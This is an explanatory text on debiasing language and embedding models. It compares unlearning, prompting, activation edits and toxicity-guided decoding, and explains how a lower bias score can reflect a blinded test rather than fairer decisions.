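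This is stronger evidence than a lower association score because the researchers measured decisions rather than the vectors they had edited. They also tested the edit on real résumés after finding the directions u in invented scenarios. An earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt template changed.

The study covers only two races and two genders, and it doesn't show whether the edited models chose better-qualified applicants. Users of closed models can't apply the edit, because it requires access to the model's activations.

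### Does a correction survive further training?

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model for a task, and correcting the original would save them from correcting every version. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption that bias in the pretrained model carries over to the fine-tuned versions, which they call the bias transfer hypothesis. In two classification tasks, reducing bias in the pretrained model did little to reduce unfairness after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data better explained the remaining disparities.

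Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with newer models. They used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Ordinary unlearning trains the model to make the stereotyped answer less likely and the other more likely. Their version adds a penalty for any gap between the two probabilities:

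L = −λ₁ L_unlearn + λ₂ L_learn + λ₃ L_gap + λ₄ L_norm

The first two terms weaken the stereotype and strengthen its opposite. L_gap is the squared difference between the two answers' probabilities, and L_norm keeps the model's other behaviour close to the original. The λ values set the weight of each term. The table shows the stereotyped answer's share of the two answers' total probability, so 50% is balanced.

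| Model | Original | Ordinary unlearning | With the gap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 69.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.7% | 0.0% | 45.4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 70.9% | 0.8% | 48.6% |

Ordinary unlearning reversed the stereotype in two of the models. A score that counted only stereotyped answers would have rated them as nearly perfect.

Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and corrected models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk. They compared three kinds of gender gap for each model and dataset. The gap was smaller in the corrected model in 23 of 27 comparisons, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

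Most of the improvements were small, though. In the income data, the gap between the shares of men and women labelled as high earners fell from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points in Llama, from 31.3 to 30.3 in Gemma, and from 34.2 to 33.1 in Phi. The correction removed only 2% to 3% of this gap, although it had removed 85% to 93% of the gap between the stereotyped and opposite answers. In the credit data, Llama's gap rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points.

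The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Arzaghi and colleagues mainly tested how often the gaps shrank, while Steed and colleagues looked at how much unfairness remained. If the training data show men earning more, a classifier trained for accuracy will learn that pattern, whatever associations the pretrained model had.

### Does bias persist after prompting?

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so its learned associations can persist more easily. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this on four models from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families, using the 3,160 pronoun sentences of WinoBias. They first measured which occupation each model preferred when simply continuing the text, then posed the same problem as a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples.

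The score for an occupation is how often the model chooses it in sentences with male pronouns minus how often it does so in sentences with female pronouns. If a model chooses "nurse" in 40% of sentences with "he" and 70% of those with "she", the score is −30 points. Across 40 occupations, the scores before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

The correlation shows that the pattern of bias persisted, but not that the bias was as large as before. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the scores fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points when the researchers asked the question directly, although the correlation stayed at 0.94. The high correlations are unsurprising, because the researchers used the same model, sentences and score both times. By contrast, earlier studies that found little transfer mostly changed the model's weights and used different measures before and after.

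Sivakumar and colleagues also tried prompts designed to reduce bias. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The last two columns show accuracy on unambiguous sentences that fit a stereotype and on those that contradict one.

| Prompt | Average bias (points) | Correct, fits stereotype | Correct, contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.8 | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 | 98.5% | 89.8% |
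| Model explains possible stereotypes, then answers | 29.0 | 98.4% | 89.6% |
| Neutral placeholders first, original words later | 5.7 | 91.4% | 89.3% |
| "All" workers in a job have the less usual gender | 18.1 | 80.5% | 95.4% |
| "Most" workers in a job have the less usual gender | 9.3 | 95.4% | 96.6% |

The placeholder method had the best bias score but made the model less accurate. One prompt, which told Llama that all flutists are men, made it better at sentences that contradict stereotypes than at those that fit them, partly reversing the bias. In the other three models, the pattern across occupations hardly changed, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.95.

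Embedding models have a similar difficulty with neutral instructions. In *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, Uriot (2024) added sentences such as "This person's gender is unknown" to descriptions of workers and embedded them with 19 models. Adding "This person is a woman" generally shifted the vectors as expected, but the models did not represent neutral statements properly. Models that ranked higher on a general benchmark had stronger biases, though they also made better use of the added context.

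A prompt is worth trying where it is the only option, but it needs testing in the setting where people will use it. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a company description undid the effect of instructions that had worked without it.

### Steering output with a toxicity classifier

A developer can also leave the model's associations alone and suppress harmful output. In one method, a classifier adjusts the probability of each possible next word:

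p′(w) ∝ p(w) × h(w)^α

Here p(w) is the language model's probability for the word w, h(w) is the classifier's estimated probability that the text will still be harmless if w comes next, and α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the model gives "gay" and "tall" the same probability, and the classifier gives them 0.5 and 1.0. With α = 2, "gay" becomes a quarter as likely as "tall". A classifier that misclassifies identity terms as insults, as early toxicity classifiers did, will therefore steer the model away from any mention of the groups they name.

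*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found that several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic also made it worse at predicting text in African American English and text that mentions minority groups. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) found a similar loss with other methods, including filtering the training data. It also found that people often disagreed when a toxicity classifier still rated a text as toxic after strong detoxification.

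These figures don't apply to current models, which are far larger. Their developers rely more on training with human or AI feedback, and on separate filters, than on adjusting each word. But the cause could remain, since a filter or a grader used in training can make the same mistakes about dialects and identity terms. To check a current model, a developer can give the versions from before and after safety training the same harmless requests, in several dialects and about several groups, then compare answer quality and refusal rates. A toxicity score alone would miss the problem, because a model can avoid writing anything toxic about gay people by never mentioning them.

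### Less bias or a blinded test?

A lower bias score may mean that a model is less biased, or only that the test can no longer detect the bias. The second explanation is more likely when the developer used the score, or something close to it, to choose the change. Projection sets the gender score to zero by definition, so a score of zero after projection is not evidence of anything else.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP's many rounds gave better WEAT scores than a single projection. They doubt that the extra rounds removed subtler bias, because most of the change came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. The better scores may be a side effect of deleting more dimensions, which changes the cosines that WEAT uses whether or not those dimensions have anything to do with gender.

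An outside test of a debiased model is useful only if it differs from the measure that guided the debiasing. To test a claim that an attribute is gone from the vectors, evaluators need to train a nonlinear classifier on new data. If the classifier recovers the attribute, the claim is false, but this doesn't show that any decision depends on the attribute. To test a claim about fair treatment, evaluators need to examine the decisions themselves.

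Suppose a correction brings the WEAT score to zero in the earlier example, where a hospital program shortlists 80 of 100 qualified women and 65 of 100 qualified men. The gap between those shortlisting rates could close, stay the same or widen, and the WEAT score could be zero in each case.

| Qualified women shortlisted | Qualified men shortlisted | What the correction did |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65 | Blinded the test and left the decisions unchanged |
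| 74 | 73 | Removed most of the bias |
| 62 | 79 | Reversed the bias |
| 40 | 40 | Closed the gap by rejecting most qualified people |

The auditor should test the program on applications that were not used to correct it, and should vary the signals of gender, including indirect ones such as membership of a women's sports team. They should also check how many unqualified people the program shortlists, since a program that shortlisted everyone would show no gap between men and women.
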